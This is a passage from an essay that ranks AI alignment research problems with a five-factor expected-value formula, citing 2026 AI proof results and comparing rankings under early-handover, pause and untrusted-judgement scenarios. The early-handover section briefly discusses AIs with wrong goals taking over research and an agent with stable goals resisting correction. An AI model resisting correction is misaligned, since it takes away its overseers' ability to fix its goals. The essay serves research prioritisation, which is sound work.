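The factor w also deserves attention. There is a 40% chance that others solve B. If persuading developers to take such work more seriously made them ten percentage points more likely to use that solution, the benefit would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 40 × 0.1 = 0.64 points, eleven times the value of the research team. Nobody knows how much effort this persuasion would take, but the calculation supports Dai's view that explaining a problem can do more good than working on it.

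### Proving and formulating in 2026

A u of 0.1 for a well-posed problem no longer looks extreme. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI. The conjecture was simple to explain, and AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from problems that Erdős posed. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach, but said Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he didn't yet fully understand the proof.

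The proof is written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct. But Lean only confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Nobody outside Alpöge's project had reported making that check.

A mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version has already appeared elsewhere. OpenAI released both for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

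AIs still struggle to put an idea into exact terms, even when a mathematician has already written it down. *AIProver* (2026) cites a test in which the best AI agent's code compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements but had the intended meaning for only 11.2%. With the paper's own method, an AI translated 36.7% of proofs correctly in at least one of four attempts, up from 15.7%, so the weakness may not last. But translating a known statement is easier than the task in Problem B, where nobody has written the statement yet.

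In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) discussed First Proof, a test that uses research problems whose answers few people have seen, and repeated its designers' caution that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, written by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. He thinks today's AIs could have sped up its invention but wouldn't have known which questions to ask. This is one person's opinion, and people have often been wrong about what AIs would soon be unable to do. For now, though, the evidence favours a lower u for A than for B.

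### The six problems under three sets of assumptions

The formula can also help rank the six real problems, but the ranking depends on what someone expects to happen. The table shows the author's own illustrative rankings under three sets of assumptions. They are based on rough judgements about the five factors, not calculated scores. "Solving" a problem here means finding an answer good enough to prevent most of the loss.

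In the first case, AIs trained with current methods take over most AI research within about three years, and the main worry is that their goals are wrong. In the second, governments stop the development of more capable AI for twenty years. In the third, the AIs that take over the research have good intentions and are excellent at mathematics and engineering, but people have no reason to trust their judgement on philosophical questions.

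| Place | Early handover, present methods | Long pause | Handover to AIs with untrusted philosophical judgement |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrigibility | Ontology identification | Metaphilosophy |
| 2 | Ontology identification | Vingean reflection | Counterfactuals and decision theory |
| 3 | Vingean reflection | Counterfactuals and decision theory | Corrigibility |
| 4 | Counterfactuals and decision theory | Corrigibility | Vingean reflection |
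| 5 | Metaphilosophy | Metaphilosophy | Logical uncertainty |
| 6 | Logical uncertainty | Logical uncertainty | Ontology identification |

**Early handover.** Corrigibility ranks first because it clearly applies to trained systems, failure could be disastrous, and developers want a solution. Its u is the most doubtful factor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an automated researcher retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the retrained model's alignment scores came close to those of the released model. But these scores cover just ten known kinds of failure. A team would do better to study how an agent with stable goals might resist correction, which such tests could miss.

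Ontology identification is second because every trained network represents the world in its own way, and engineers could quickly apply a good definition of what counts as finding a concept there. People need an answer on Vingean reflection at this handover, but three years is very little time for a problem on which strong mathematicians have made limited progress. Decision theory's rank benefits because companies could use results about how models treat their own copies, though counterfactuals remain very hard. Metaphilosophy has a large L, but there is little chance that anyone will both solve it and persuade a company to use the answer within three years. Logical uncertainty is last because much of the remaining work consists of proofs that AIs will probably be able to produce.

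Under a long pause, corrigibility falls from first to fourth, and the three problems below it each move up one place. Twenty years would give researchers time for work that can't be divided, so d rises for ontology identification, Vingean reflection and counterfactuals. Decision theory also becomes more relevant, because developers would have time to try designs in which people write the top-level reasoning themselves. Corrigibility's u falls because company researchers would also have twenty years, and would probably spend much of that time on such a visible problem.

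The bottom two places stay the same. Metaphilosophy gains from the extra time, but philosophers have already had centuries and still lack an agreed way to recognise a correct answer. Someone who thinks a pause would produce such a method would rank metaphilosophy higher.

**Untrusted philosophical judgement.** Every place in this ranking differs from the first column. Metaphilosophy rises from fifth to first and decision theory from fourth to second, because an AI's answer to a philosophical question isn't much use if nobody can tell whether to believe it. Their u therefore stays high however clever the AIs become. Corrigibility drops to third because AIs could do much of the technical work on it, though people would badly want to be able to reverse a philosophical mistake.

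Vingean reflection drops one place because AIs could supply the proofs and run the tests, leaving people to decide what evidence justifies trust. Logical uncertainty rises one place because proving more theorems wouldn't be enough for AIs to settle what standards a limited reasoner should meet. Ontology identification falls from second place to last because, once people can say what would count as finding a concept, they can test an AI's answer. They can change the relevant activity in the network and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

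This column assumes that company leaders share the distrust. If they don't, they may see no need for a theory of good philosophical reasoning, and w for metaphilosophy could fall far enough to put decision theory first. If they also ignored work on decision theory, corrigibility would rank first again.

Someone who is unsure which case to expect should average each problem's V across the cases, weighted by their probability, rather than average its ranks. Suppose a team on Vingean reflection is worth 0.03 points in all three cases, while a team on metaphilosophy is worth 0.10 in the third case and 0.01 in the other two. Vingean reflection ranks higher in two of the three cases. But if the third case has a 40% chance, metaphilosophy is worth 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046 on average and is the better choice.

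Early deadlines also deserve somewhat more weight than their probability alone would give them, because other people will have done less work by then. If returns are logarithmic, one more researcher-year adds about three times as much when the total is 130 researcher-years as when it is 400.

### Guesses multiplied together

All five factors are guesses, and multiplying them increases the uncertainty. Suppose each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent. The typical error in V is then a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, so A's 0.096 could easily be 0.02 or 0.45. Comparing two problems involves ten guesses, so the typical error in the ratio of their scores is a factor of 2^√10, or about nine. In the first comparison, A scores only 1.7 times as high as B. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, A has about a 60% chance of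 being the better problem.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of a hundred, and treats gaps of three points or less as close. By that standard, A and B are practically tied before and after the reversal. A ranking is still somewhat more reliable than the scores behind it, because some errors affect every problem equally. For example, if companies are half as likely to use theoretical work as people think, every w is too high but the order stays the same.

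Single best guesses are especially misleading for d. Suppose others will do 100 researcher-years of work on a problem, a new team will add 20, and the best guess is that a solution needs 110. The team looks certain to make the difference. But if the true requirement could be anything from 11 to 1,100 researcher-years, with each doubling equally likely, the team adds only ln(120/100) ÷ ln(100), or about a 4% chance of success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes this mistake and recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that you probably won't make the difference and working on the problem anyway if the small chance is worth enough.

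The same post shows how multiplying averages can mislead. A mastermind tosses a coin to choose between two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average reward is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them makes the attempt seem worth about $250. (The post's own figures are ten times too high, but this doesn't affect the point.) The attempt is actually worth less than $1, because the $1,000 reward comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle.

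Something similar could happen with L and w. Suppose companies are equally likely to be careful or to race each other. If they are careful, L is 10 and w is 0.8. If they race, L is 50 and w is 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives 30 × 0.45 = 13.5, but the correct figure is the average of 8 and 5, which is 6.5. People who argue for a problem tend to describe a race when they explain the danger and careful companies when they explain how the research would help.

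### Problems that depend on each other

The formula scores each problem separately, but some solutions are useless without others. If preventing a catastrophe requires solving both corrigibility and ontology identification, the value of work on one is proportional to the chance that somebody solves the other. Raising that chance from 20% to 30% makes work on the first problem 50% more valuable. Funding both can then be better than funding only the higher-scoring one.

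Someone who gives all six problems an L of 40 has listed 240 points of risk, which is more than the total possible. Each value could still be correct, because if a plan needs all six solutions, whichever one arrives last completes it and removes most of the danger. But the six values can't be added together, because the sum would count the same points several times.

A solution may also help with other problems without being necessary for them. In a comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a reader proposed working backwards from the questions that alignment will eventually require people to answer. Among those that people can already start on, the reader would prefer questions whose answers help with the others and are less likely to bring advanced AI sooner. Wentworth's search for bottlenecks is a more developed version of this idea. In the formula, such help should increase L only by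 the risk it removes from the other problems.

### Who would do the work

So far d has been an average team's chance of solving a problem, but real teams differ in ability. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A much smaller difference can change the ranking here. If a team has a 5% chance of solving B instead of 2%, its work on B would be worth 0.144 points, and it should choose B over A unless it is also unusually good at A.

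Personal fit matters more to a researcher than to a funder, who can look for someone else. Altair set decision theory aside partly because it had never much interested him. That is a sensible use of the criterion, since people seldom do their best work on a subject that bores them. But 80,000 Hours warns that people underestimate how interested they can become in a new subject. A mathematician who has spent ten years on logical uncertainty may think it suits them best only because they are used to it.

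### One winner or a portfolio

A funder with money for two teams shouldn't automatically put both on the problem with the highest score. If a second team on A would add half as much as the first, it would be worth 0.048 points, less than a first team on B.

A second team working on problem A may add more than half as much as the first. If each team has an independent 2% chance of solving A, they will hardly ever both succeed, so the second adds 98% as much as the first. It adds much less only if the first team has taken the best ideas or if both rely on the same assumption, since both fail if that assumption is wrong.

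The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna therefore recommended in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that teams work under different assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble present systems. People who expect a close resemblance tend to experiment on current models, and others tend to prefer theory. She also recommended varying the assumption about whether a powerful AI will be a single unified agent, as MIRI's researchers assumed, or a collection of parts that can check one another.

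Krakovna thought a line of research was worth supporting if it covered a reasonable assumption that others had ignored. MIRI's work was controversial, but she considered it quite useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. The argument is stronger now that MIRI has closed its agent-foundations team, because fewer people cover those assumptions.

An obvious weakness of Krakovna's advice is that a group may be alone in making an assumption because the assumption is false. She limits the advice to reasonable assumptions but doesn't say how unlikely one can be and still count. The factor a helps because it lowers the rank of problems that depend on unlikely assumptions. If an assumption has a 5% chance of being true, a problem that depends on it scores one-sixteenth as high as A on that factor and has to make up the difference on the others. Being the only team to cover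 the assumption can raise u and perhaps d, but not a.

She also mentions choosing among proposals by lottery, after removing the weak ones. This loses little when the scores are so uncertain. If A and B really are worth 0.096 and 0.058 points, tossing a coin between them loses 0.019 points on average compared with always choosing A. In return, the funder doesn't rely entirely on one reviewer's guesses.

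For the six problems, a funder with three teams could assign one to the top-ranked problem in each column: corrigibility, ontology identification and metaphilosophy. One team would then be working on the top problem whichever set of assumptions turned out to be right. Putting all three on corrigibility would be better only if the funder was confident of an early handover and the teams had different ideas about how to solve the problem.
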